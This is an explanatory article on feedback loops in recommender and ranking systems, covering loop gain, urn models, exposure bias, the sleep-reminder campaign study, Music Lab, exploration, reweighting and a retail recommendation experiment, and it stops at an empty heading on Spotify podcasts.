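# Feedback loops in recommender and ranking systems, and whether they cause gradual or abrupt change

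## How a recommender comes to learn from its own effects

A recommender system is software that scores items for a user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Recommender systems pick the videos on YouTube and TikTok, the products on an Amazon page and the posts in most social media feeds. Engineers also call a recommender a ranking system when its output is an ordered list. According to the tutorial *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommended items now make up the great majority of what people consume on such platforms. The tutorial treats users, software and content creators as one coupled system.

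Early recommenders in the late 1990s matched people with similar histories. If three strangers liked the same films as Peter and all three also liked *Forrest Gump*, the system recommended it to Peter. Around the time of the Netflix Prize, a prediction contest of the late 2000s, the field turned to forecasting ratings. The dominant method gave each user and each film a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, then predicted a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Few people rate what they watch, though, so commercial systems mostly predict engagement, meaning recorded responses such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares.

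Users can click only on recommendations they are shown, so engagement data depends on each user's exposure, meaning what the system shows them, whether or not they respond. In a feedback loop, exposure shapes behaviour, behaviour becomes training data, and the retrained system determines the next exposure. When the loop moves exposure or interests ever further from where they began, researchers call it a degenerate feedback loop, a term that Jiang and colleagues defined mathematically in 2019.

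### One trip round a video feed

When someone finishes a YouTube video on mending a bicycle, a panel suggests what to watch next. YouTube holds billions of videos, far too many to examine individually before the panel appears, so a fast first stage called retrieval selects a smaller set of candidates. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model from Google's Gemini family does part of this work. The model receives roughly the last 100 watches, some features of the user and the current video, and generates short codes, each standing for a video that the user is likely to engage with. Other retrievers add more candidates. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* (2025) reports that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, runs hundreds of retrievers.

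Scoring comes next. Slower and more careful models estimate how the user would respond to each candidate. On short-video apps the estimate is often a number of seconds, and *Generative Regression Based Watch Time Prediction for Short-Video Recommendation* (2024) describes a live system that gives priority to the items with the longest predicted watch times. X, formerly Twitter, combines many forecasts. Its ranking model, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains, predicts the chance that a user will like a post, reply to it, linger on it, block its author and so on. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

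score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

For example, if a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. The probabilities come from data, and the retraining described below keeps changing them. People at the company typically set the weights.

The system then shows the top few candidates and drops the rest. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that this turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility, even if every score is correct. Some companies now combine retrieval and scoring in a single model, but the feedback loop has the same structure. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, sends a quarter of its requests through such a model, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

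When a user watches a video, skips it, or leaves, the system logs the response. Someone has to decide which responses count as good. One of Douyin's retrievers counts a video as a success if the user watches it for more than two seconds. Another learns from videos that people finish, and *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* warns that such a retriever can score better by serving shorter videos while total watch time falls. YouTube's language model is trained to predict videos that users clicked, and a handcrafted reward determines which clicks the engineers sample for training.

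A recommender learns from its own effects when it is retrained on users' responses to what it showed them. YouTube's model takes in about 250 million training examples a day. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, built for this retraining. One stream carries user actions, and another carries the data the model had about the user and the item at the time. A program pairs the two, even when a user buys an item days after seeing it. Training machines update the model as the paired examples come in, and every few minutes they send the most recently changed parameters to the machines that serve users. On such a system, one viewer's tap can alter another viewer's feed within minutes.

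### Where the output gets into the input

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. For a video feed, the loop most certain to occur is the one that changes the data. Watch time depends on what the system suggested earlier, and Pagan and colleagues note that this holds even for a user whose interests never change. A feedback loop can therefore form without any change in the user's tastes. The usual remedy is exploration, showing items the system is unsure about in order to learn about them.

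The data also changes when people leave. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simulated platform with 1,000 users in groups of 495 and 505. At each step, members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and members of the larger group, who are slightly more interested in the content, have a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none quits, and the replacement is more likely to belong to whichever group is already more common. The smaller group shrinks to a tiny share of the population, although the groups started almost equal in size and no one's tastes changed. Quitting after a single miss is a harsh assumption, and it makes the group shrink faster than it would if users were more patient.

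Tastes are the second entry point, and a more contested one. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break the loop into three links: what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The algorithm determines only the first link, while psychology and the rest of society determine the other two. Stray and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 2023 and judged that each link probably exists in some form, often with small effects, but they found no study of a real recommender that had measured all three consistently enough to connect them.

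De Pasquale and colleagues describe how creators also move towards formats and topics that draw engagement, which changes the pool of items available for later recommendations. This is probably the slowest form of feedback and the hardest to reverse. If people give up making slow, careful bicycle tutorials, for example, the system can't recommend the videos they would have made, however its ranking is adjusted.

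### Bubbles, echo chambers and two kinds of diversity

Cass Sunstein popularized "echo chamber" as a term for the internet in 2001, and Eli Pariser did the same for "filter bubble" in 2011. Researchers have since redefined both so often that Stray and colleagues consider them too muddled for empirical work. The terms become more usable if each names a different part of the feedback loop. A filter bubble then means that the system shows a user only a limited selection of content, and an echo chamber means that repeated exposure makes the user's interest grow or shrink. A chess enthusiast who sees only chess but likes it no more or less than before is in a filter bubble without an echo chamber, while the reverse is true of someone with a mixed feed whose interest in one topic grows each time they see it.

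Diversity needs a similar separation. Individual diversity is how varied one user's consumption is, and aggregate diversity is how evenly all users' consumption is spread over items. The two can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Three viewers each make four plays from a catalogue of videos A, B, C and D. At first, each viewer plays only one favourite. Then a recommender introduces everyone to a second video.

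| Views, before → after | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 4 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Viewer 2 | 0 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Viewer 3 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Total | 4 → 6 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 2 | 0 → 0 |

Every viewer now watches two videos where there used to be one, so individual diversity has doubled. The totals, meanwhile, have gone from 4, 4, 4, 0 to 6, 4, 2, 0. The standard measure of such unevenness is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all items get equal attention, to near 1, when one item gets all of it. To compute it, take the difference between every pair of items, counting each pair in both directions, add up the differences, and divide by 2n² times the average, where n is the number of items:

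G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n² × average)

The average here is 3 views, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 3 = 96. Before the recommender, three pairs differ by 4, which gives 12, or 24 counted both ways, and G = 24/96 = 0.25. Afterwards the differences are 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2, which makes 20, or 40 both ways, and G = 40/96 ≈ 0.42. Aggregate diversity has fallen. (With only four items the coefficient cannot exceed 0.75; the ceiling approaches 1 as the catalogue grows.)

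Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, found the same pattern in simulated shoppers using a recommender designed to penalize popular products. The average number of different products per buyer rose from 1.67 to 1.83, but sales became more concentrated, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.72 to 0.74, because buyers were discovering the same new products.

The answer can depend on the measure, however. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) also apply the Gini formula to each user's history, counting only items the user has consumed at least once. On that measure, all three viewers in the table score 0 both before and after, because four plays of a single video are perfectly evenly distributed when that video is the only one counted. He and colleagues at YouTube measure aggregate exposure by the number of distinct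 videos that make up 95% of what a retriever shows. They report that this number was 2.6 times as high for their language model as for the older model on long videos, and 13 times as high on short ones.

### Loop gain

How much any of this matters depends on how strongly the loop returns what goes into it. Suppose a newspaper links to a video and brings it 100 extra views. The retrained system gives the video more exposure, which brings another 50 views, and those bring 25, and so on. Loop gain, or *g*, is the size at which a small disturbance returns after one trip round the loop, as a multiple of its original size. In this case g is 0.5. A disturbance of 1 adds up over all its trips to

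1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

so g = 0.5 doubles it, and the newspaper's 100 views end up as 200. At g = 0.9 the multiplier is ten and the same link is worth 1,000 views. At exactly 1, every trip adds as much as the one before. Above 1, every trip adds more, and the sum has no limit.

Damping is anything that shrinks a disturbance as it goes round the loop, such as new videos that crowd out the old, users' boredom, or a correction by the operator. The loop's effect also depends on the adoption rate, which is Barlacchi and colleagues' term for the share of a user's choices taken from recommendations rather than made independently. At an adoption rate of zero, the system's suggestions cannot affect behaviour. Retraining every few minutes speeds up the loop but does not in itself raise the gain, so a loop with a gain of 0.5 just settles sooner.

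Loops with g slightly below 1 and slightly above 1 look much alike at first. The original disturbance and its first two returns add up to 2.71 at g = 0.9 and 3.31 at g = 1.1. After fifty returns, the totals are about 10 and about 1,280.

Climate scientists use the same calculation for warming that melts ice, which exposes darker ground and causes more warming. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) shows that the response explodes as the feedback approaches 1 only if the system is essentially linear, meaning that its response stays in proportion to the push. A recommender is not linear, because a video can't gain more viewers than there are people. Stray and colleagues add that people have limited hours, hear from friends and family, and often use feeds with a built-in diversity rule. A real loop with a gain above 1 therefore grows until something lowers the gain, and then settles in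 a new state.

### Four kinds of change

Gradual drift is change that accumulates in small steps, with no point at which behaviour changes in kind. Each small increase in the cause produces a small increase in the effect, but the total can become large. For example, a platform is drifting if its Gini coefficient rises gradually from 0.70 to 0.80 over two years.

In a regime change, the system jumps to a different pattern of behaviour when some quantity passes a threshold. For example, raising the adoption rate from 0.4 to 0.5 might barely affect concentration, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 sends most views to a handful of videos. A steep rise alone is not enough to count as a regime change, since every hit song rises steeply in popularity. *Extreme sensitivity and climate tipping points* (Ashwin and von der Heydt, 2019) studies a model climate with two stable regimes and finds that its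 measured sensitivity takes extreme values when it tips between them.

Hysteresis is a change that persists after its cause is removed, and an observer can test for it by reducing the cause again. In the same example, the loop would show hysteresis if views stayed concentrated after the adoption rate fell back to 0.4, where they had earlier been spread out. The observer has to wait before drawing that conclusion, because a loop with a gain near 1 recovers slowly and can look like one that will not recover.

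Operator-made change comes from the company altering the ranking rule, not from the loop. Tripling the weight on replies would rearrange every feed on X at the next refresh, whatever the loop gain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms frequently adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already revised its published ones once. When X released new ranking code in January 2026, Elon Musk promised a release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Many individual changes are tiny. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) reports that Snapchat launched a language-model retriever that raised viewing time by 0.37%, and engineers on mature video apps regard 0.1% as a significant gain. Operator-made change can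 thus be slow and cumulative, while a sudden break in a platform's history may simply be the result of a new release. The best check is a group of users whom the company left on the old rule, because if they show no break, the operator probably caused it.

These distinctions matter for AI more widely because recommenders are among the largest systems that learn from people whose behaviour they also influence. If such loops only change gradually, people can notice problems while they are small and have time to correct them. If the loops have thresholds, a long period without problems is much weaker evidence of safety. *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping* (2011) explains why for climate systems. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of how fast small disturbances die away is not enough to calculate the probability of tipping, which also depends on the amount of noise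 and on how the system departs from linearity. The departure from linearity is much harder to estimate. Similarly, an operator who measured a loop gain of 0.6 would know how the feed currently absorbs small shocks, but not how far it was from a threshold.

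## Training on records of only what was shown

A recommender can misjudge an item and never correct the mistake, even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose two videos each get a click from one in ten people who see them. The system tries each video on 50 viewers, and by luck the first gets six clicks and the second gets four. The estimated click rates are now 12% and 8%, so the system shows only the first video from then on. After another 1,000 showings, the first video's estimate has fallen to about 10%, the true rate. The second video's estimate is still 8% because nobody has seen it since, so the system still ranks the first higher. The system keeps collecting data on items it overrates, which brings their estimates down, but it stops showing items it underrates and so never gets the clicks that would raise theirs.

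Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, trace the problem to how platforms collect data. A platform records what people do with videos it picked for them, not with videos assigned at random as in an experiment. A missing click may mean that the user saw the video and passed, or that the user never saw it, so software that counts both as dislike treats lack of exposure as evidence against the video. Clicks are ambiguous too, since people tend to click whatever is at the top of a list. Users also skew the data by choosing what to rate. Chen and colleagues cite a survey that compared ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items people had picked for themselves. People mostly choose to rate things they like, and they are more likely to rate things that are particularly good or bad.

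In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call it algorithmic confounding when developers train a system on behaviour that earlier recommendations influenced, without accounting for that influence. The data then mixes what people like with what the system showed them.

### Two equal items in an urn

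A small model shows how far early luck can carry an item. Two equally good items, A and B, start with one click each. At each step the system shows one of them, with a probability proportional to its past clicks *n* raised to a power *a*:

P(show A) = n_Aᵃ / (n_Aᵃ + n_Bᵃ)

The exponent a sets how strongly the system favours the item that is ahead. If A leads B by 4 to 1 in clicks, it leads by 4ᵃ to 1 in exposure. Viewers are equally likely to click either item when they see it, so new clicks split in the same proportion as exposure. Mathematicians call this an urn model because at a = 1 it works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

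| a | Next click goes to an item that has 80% of past clicks | Result in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% of the time | The shares even out |
| 1 | 80% of the time | Any final share is possible |
| 2 | 94% of the time | One item ends up with everything |

Below 1, the leader gets a smaller share of new clicks than it has of old ones, so its lead shrinks. At exactly 1, the leader's expected share stays the same. Starting from 1–1, the first click makes the count 2–1 one way or the other. The second makes it 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with a probability of one third (for 3–1, that is 1/2 × 2/3). After any number of clicks, every possible split is equally likely. An item's share eventually settles, but it may settle at 5% or at 70%, and a second run with the same two items would probably end somewhere else.

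Above 1, the lead feeds on itself. At a = 2, the probability that A gets every click from the first one onwards is

1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … ≈ 0.27

The same is true of B, so in about 54% of runs the item that gets the first click also gets every later one. In the other runs, the losing item gets a few clicks and then no more. At a = 1 the corresponding product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which shrinks to zero, so both items keep getting clicks.

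A better item that has fallen behind does not always catch up. Suppose B gets twice as many clicks per showing as A, but A already leads by 4 to 1. At a = 1, A gets four times the exposure and therefore twice the clicks, which is less than its existing lead, so B catches up. At a = 2, A gets 16 times the exposure and eight times the clicks, so its lead grows.

The exponent *a* acts as the loop gain. An item whose share of past clicks is one percentage point above half gets a share of exposure about *a* points above half. Crossing a = 1 is a regime change because it produces a different kind of outcome, but the change need not be quick. Because the urn keeps every old click, a small lead grows only in proportion to the total number of clicks raised to the power a − 1. At a = 1.5, the lead doubles each time the total quadruples. At a = 1.1, the total has to grow about a thousandfold for the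 lead to double. With less history to outweigh new clicks, a system that learned only from the past month's clicks would, at a = 1.1, multiply a small lead by roughly 1.1 every month and double it in a little over seven months. An observer could easily mistake the growth in either system for gradual drift.

### Simulations with many users

The urn leaves out personalization. Chaney and colleagues include it in a simulated platform of 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive at every step, and each user picks one item per step. Users know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them, but they favour the top of the list, so an item in tenth place has to appeal to a user about six times as much as the item in first place to be chosen over it. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, although its training schedules add up to 100. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes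 a simulation tool, also used 100 steps to replicate the study.

Chaney and colleagues ran four common types of recommender, based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices and matrix factorization (the method of giving each user and item a list of numbers). They compared these with a random recommender and an ideal one that knows every user's true preferences. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users who have each chosen four items, two of them in common, score 2/6, or 0.33.

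When the researchers trained each system once, halfway through, users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations and then drifted back. When they retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing, with no corresponding benefit to users. The worst-served users tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. Systems that made users about equally alike could still distribute consumption differently, and matrix factorization distributed it more unequally than attribute matching did.

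Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, reproduced this result and found that part of it depends on who counts as a user's nearest neighbour. The original study paired each user with whoever the recommender currently rated as most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead, a one-line difference in the code, and found that matrix factorization and attribute matching made users less alike than ideal recommendations did. The original pairing probably exaggerates the effect, because a recommender infers similarity largely from past choices and so tends to pair users whose choices already overlap. But the original study also compared users paired at random, and there too every system except the random recommender made choices more alike than ideal recommendations did. That finding is safer to rely on because it does not depend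 on any judgement of similarity.

Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated users choosing from a catalogue of items. A teacher model set the users' preferences, while a student model, trained only on their past choices, recommended items and was retrained on what they chose next. The same item could be popular in one run of the simulation and obscure in another. Popularity varied less between runs, and recommendations were more accurate, when the system recommended some random items alongside those it predicted users would like. An item's success in such a loop can depend on chance as well as on how much people like it. In the Music Lab experiment, popularity varied similarly among real listeners, with different songs becoming hits in separate groups.

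### The sleep-reminder experiment

Platforms rarely let outsiders see how a live loop responds to a push. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse one such push on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 actors, singers, comedians and other celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. It assigned a random 10% of its users to the campaign. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a constant *b* to the score of every reminder video:

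score = f(user, video, context) + b

The platform did not tell the researchers the value of *b*. The boost made a reminder more likely to reach the feed, and it switched off for each user once a reminder had appeared, so each person got at most one boosted video. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day.

The campaign group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Both figures are intention-to-treat estimates, which compare everyone in each group, including people who never saw a reminder. Only 18.48% of the campaign group received one, compared with 2.26% of the control group, who got theirs through the ordinary ranking. If the campaign affected only the extra 16.22% whom it reached, the effect on each of them would be about six times larger, with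 a reminder raising late-night use by 93% and total use by 13.5%.

The difference outlasted the campaign. In weekly intention-to-treat estimates, late-night use was 13.8% higher than the control group's during the campaign, 6.9% higher in the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth week after it. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks and then became indistinguishable from the control group's. Those six estimates are each about twice their standard error, so the lasting effect on total use is much less certain than the effect at night.

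Luo and colleagues explain the persistence with an "inaction zone". A system that estimates a user's interest in celebrities too low shows few celebrity videos, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. In their model, the system also changes the feed only when its estimate has moved far enough to be worth the trouble:

ω × |θ − m₀| > Δ

Here θ is the user's true preference, m₀ is the system's current estimate, ω is the fraction of the gap between them that new data would close, and Δ is the smallest movement that triggers an update. As an invented example, suppose celebrity videos should make up 6% of a user's feed, the system's estimate is 2%, and Δ is one percentage point. Routine data would close a tenth of the four-point gap, or 0.4 points, which is too little to trigger an update. A campaign that shows the user more celebrities might close half the gap, or two points,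 which is enough. The share of celebrity videos then rises to 4% and stays there after the campaign ends.

An inaction zone would combine a threshold with hysteresis, so the effect of a small push would disappear, but a slightly larger push would cause a lasting change. The data only partly supports this, because the late-night effect nearly halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign, which looks more like a slow return to normal than a new resting point. The cause of the zone is also unclear. Luo and colleagues suggest retraining costs, engineering friction and internal approval thresholds, and treat Δ as a simplification rather than a value an engineer could look up. The ranking cut-off could have the same effect without any of these, since a video whose score rises from far below the cut-off to just below it still isn't shown.

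It is hard to see how a single video could have an effect this large. The platform serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, or some 3,200 over the eight days, and the campaign boosted at most one of them. Yet a 13.5% rise in total use is about 15 extra minutes a day for someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours on the app. The late-night result is unlikely to be due to chance, since in the weekly data it is about 15 times its standard error. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as one would expect, and neither did live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking system does not control. The assignment to the campaign almost certainly changed behaviour, but it is unclear how.

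If the recommender learned that these users liked celebrities, their feeds should contain more celebrity videos. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommended videos was 0.58% higher in relative terms, or about 2.04% instead of 2.03%. Multiplying the increase by six, to allow for people the campaign did not reach, gives only one more celebrity video every three or four days. Games gained more, about four extra videos a day by the same calculation, although they were a less obvious category to benefit. Luo and colleagues find that the categories that gained the most were those that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. They also expected the largest shift among users who previously had a moderate amount of celebrity content in their feeds. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to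 distinguish from zero.

Changes this small in the mix of categories can't explain why late-night use rose by an estimated 43% in the week after the campaign among the people it reached. Luo and colleagues attribute much of the rest to better recommendations within each category, because users watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category. Users would also do this if they had simply grown fonder of the app. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out, but they cite the flat live-stream figures as evidence against it.

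The extra viewing is a more believable explanation. A familiar face might hold someone's attention at 2 a.m. and keep them watching for another half hour, and the system would log dozens of extra responses. The next night's feed would then be better, and the person would stay longer again. If so, the initial disturbance was a long session rather than one video, and the loop only had to sustain part of the extra viewing. The experiment cannot test this explanation because it had no third group that got the reminders while the recommender ignored their responses. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that a minor ranking change can have a lasting effect opposite to its purpose, but weaker evidence that the recommender's learning was responsible.

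The true effect may be even larger, because the platform trains its models on everyone's data together. Anything it learned from the campaign group may have changed the control group's feeds too, which would shrink the measured difference. However, among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, those in the campaign group used it about 2% less at night than those in the control group. That estimate is only marginally significant, but if it is right, the reminders worked as intended on people without the habit.

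### Exploration

Luo and colleagues describe the campaign as forced exploration, because it made the system try content it would normally leave out. Deliberate exploration works the same way. The simplest version reserves a fixed fraction of exposure for items picked at random. The system records how people respond to these items, updates its estimates, and fills the rest of the feed with its best guesses.

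Suppose the system in the urn model sets aside 10% of exposure and divides it equally between the two items. The loop gain is then 0.9 × a. At a = 1.05 the gain is 0.945, which is below 1, so the shares even out again. At a = 2 the gain is 1.8 and one item still dominates, but its share levels off at about 95% of clicks. The other item keeps about 5%, which is enough for the system to continue measuring its quality.

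Choosing videos purely at random is inefficient because it gives as much exposure to videos whose appeal the system can already estimate well as to new ones. Production systems therefore use bandit algorithms, which give more exposure to items with uncertain estimates and reduce it as the uncertainty falls. *Online Matching* (2023) describes one at YouTube that updates in real time, so it can drop a poor video soon after the first weak responses.

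Exploration gives unproven videos slots that could have gone to proven ones. *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Le and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual belief that exploration makes the product worse in the short term but improves it later through better predictions. The short-term harm is easier to measure than the later benefit. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), at Google, note that ordinary A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions of a system, often show that exploration has a neutral or negative effect on engagement. This is partly because both groups draw on the same pool of videos. If exploration in one group turns up a good video, the system can recommend it to the other group too, so the benefit doesn't show up as a difference between the groups.

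Google's researchers avoided this problem by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the videos. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports a one-month test of this design on a platform with billions of users, in which the treated group's feed had a slot reserved for new uploads. The slot increased the number of videos that went on to earn a certain number of good clicks in the seven days after they left it and had to compete normally. Creators in the treated group also uploaded more than those in the control group, and the gap widened as the test went on. The researchers describe the effect on short-term engagement as minor.

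A platform may also recover some of what it loses by exploring, because responses to unfamiliar items can teach a model more than further responses to familiar ones. Bi and colleagues likewise judge exploration by its effect on the pool of content, and they use live experiments to connect growth in that pool to users' long-term experience. However, the platform ran all of these experiments itself, and it measured success by the supply of videos and by engagement, on which the sleep campaign would have scored well.

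### Reweighting

Engineers can also correct the data after collecting it. They weight each response by one divided by its propensity, the probability that the system would show that item to that user. A response from someone who was unlikely to see the item stands in for similar people who did not see it.

For example, suppose a system has 200 users, 100 of them cyclists, and a video about bicycle repair. If everyone saw the video, 50 cyclists and 10 of the others would click, so the true click rate is 30%. But the system shows it to each cyclist with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.2. The correction takes four steps.

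1. Record what happens. The system shows the video to 80 cyclists, who click 40 times, and to 20 others, who click twice.
2. Compute the raw click rate. It is 42 clicks out of 100 showings, or 42%, which is too high because most of the audience were cyclists.
3. Divide each click by its propensity. The cyclists' clicks come to 40/0.8 = 50 and the others' to 2/0.2 = 10.
4. Divide the total by the number of users. This gives 60/200 = 30%, the true rate.

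The same method can prevent runaway feedback in the urn model. If A has 95% of the exposure and B has 5%, then 95 clicks on A count as 95/0.95 = 100 and five clicks on B count as 5/0.05 = 100. A system that ranked the items by these totals would rank them equally, regardless of their history. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues tried reweighting in their simulation and report that it could both raise users' benefit and lower their excess similarity.

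Reweighting gives unreliable estimates for items that are very rarely shown. If the system shows the bicycle video to non-cyclists with a probability of 0.01, then about nine times out of ten it gets no clicks from them and estimates their total as zero. Otherwise it usually gets one click, which it counts as 100. The true figure is 10, so the estimates are right on average, but any single estimate is badly wrong. Engineers can limit the largest weights, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the original bias. If the probability is zero, there is nothing to reweight, and a system that always shows its top-scoring items gives everything else a probability of zero. Reweighting therefore requires exploration, so that every item has some chance of appearing, and a record of that chance. Chaney and colleagues urge companies at least to log which recommender was running when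 they collected each piece of data.

Few researchers have tested whether such corrections last. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for corrections tested on live users or through repeated retraining, and found 24. More than half of these measured only performance, such as click rates, and not fairness. Most work in the field tests a correction once, on a fixed set of old logs. Such a test cannot detect a correction that succeeds at first but stops working after many rounds of retraining, as happens in simulations that Stoecker and colleagues cite.

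## Attention concentrating on popular items, and narrowing for each user

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions, so evidence that a recommender concentrates attention on popular items doesn't show that it narrows what each user consumes, or vice versa.

### Eight copies of one music market

An item's popularity can make it more popular even without a personalized recommender. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly placed a fifth of its visitors in an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to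 the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

The experiment ran twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, and the site shuffled their order for each visitor. In the second, each world listed the songs in one column, most downloaded first, while the independent group saw a column in random order. The sorted column is a very simple ranking system that updates with every download.

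In both experiments, downloads were more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, in all eight worlds than in the independent group, where nobody could see what others had done. Success was also harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by comparing each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and adding up the differences. A song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another adds eight percentage points to that pair's total. The differences were larger on average than those between two random halves of the independent group. The songs that did best in the independent group never did very badly in any world, and the ones that did worst never did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

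Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues attributed this to a stronger social signal, but sorting the list also moved popular songs to where people look first, so some visitors may have clicked the top song without caring about its count. The audiences also differed. According to the paper's supplement, women made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second, because Salganik and colleagues recruited them from different parts of a youth website. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the worlds and the independent group within each experiment, since the site assigned visitors at random.

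In the supplement, the Gini coefficient stayed fairly stable as visitors arrived, and the researchers concluded that more visitors would probably not have changed the result much. Early luck decided which songs became hits, but no song took the whole market. A slow rise, like that of the urn model just above *a* = 1, would be hard to see in worlds with only about 1,000 downloads each. Music Lab can't show whether individual users' listening narrowed, because each person took part only once and the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none.

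### An online shop with and without recommendations

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) measured both kinds of diversity using data from a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. Of the 1,138,238 users, 876,301 saw no recommendations. Another 137,167 saw a panel on each product page showing items that buyers of that product had also bought. The remaining 124,770 saw a similar panel based on what people had viewed.

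Aggregate diversity fell with both panels. The Gini coefficients for views and purchases were higher than in the control group, with less than a one in a thousand probability of differences that large arising by chance. The effect was larger for the purchase-based panel. Lee and Hosanagar sorted products into subcategories such as speakers and desktop computers, and the most popular ones gained market share:

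| Share of purchases going to | No recommendations | Purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|
| The most popular subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| The five most popular | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| The most popular quarter | 81.5% | 84.0% |

Less popular products lost market share even though they sold more with the purchase-based panel than without it. Buyers who saw the panel bought 5% more items on average, and some of the extra sales went to niche products, but popular products gained more.

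Diversity for each shopper hardly changed. The Gini coefficients for individual shoppers were slightly lower with the panels, which means slightly more variety, but Lee and Hosanagar treat the differences as insignificant. When they repeated the analysis within each of the shop's 16 departments, they found few significant results, and some showed more variety and others less.

The measure left little room for any other result, because Lee and Hosanagar calculated each shopper's coefficient over all the subcategories in the shop, including those where the shopper bought nothing. With 500 subcategories, someone who buys one item scores 0.998, and someone who buys equally from two subcategories scores 0.996. Most buyers bought a single item during the fortnight, so the averages were all around 0.998 and differed only in the fifth decimal place.

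Lee and Hosanagar found better evidence of exploration by looking at which subcategories had buyers in common. The most popular subcategory shared at least one buyer with 43 others in the control group, and with 61 in the group shown the purchase-based panel. They conclude that recommendations led people to explore, but led similar people to the same kinds of products. The increase probably overstates the exploration a little, because a subcategory that more than doubles its market share will share buyers with more of the others even if nobody becomes more adventurous.

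The leading film genre had a share 11 percentage points higher with the purchase-based panel (comedy) than in the control group (action). People who saw the panel also bought films from more genres. That fits the rest of the results, but only 993 people in the whole experiment bought a film.

The experiment is much better evidence about recommendations than about a feedback loop. The shop trained the system on 60 days of data from the whole site, then updated it every three days, which allows only about four updates in two weeks. If the updates also used data from the whole site, most of the new data came from the 77% of users who saw no recommendations. Their choices would have weakened any tendency of the panels to reinforce their own effects. A shop that showed the panels to everyone for a year could get a different result.

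### Podcasts on Spotify

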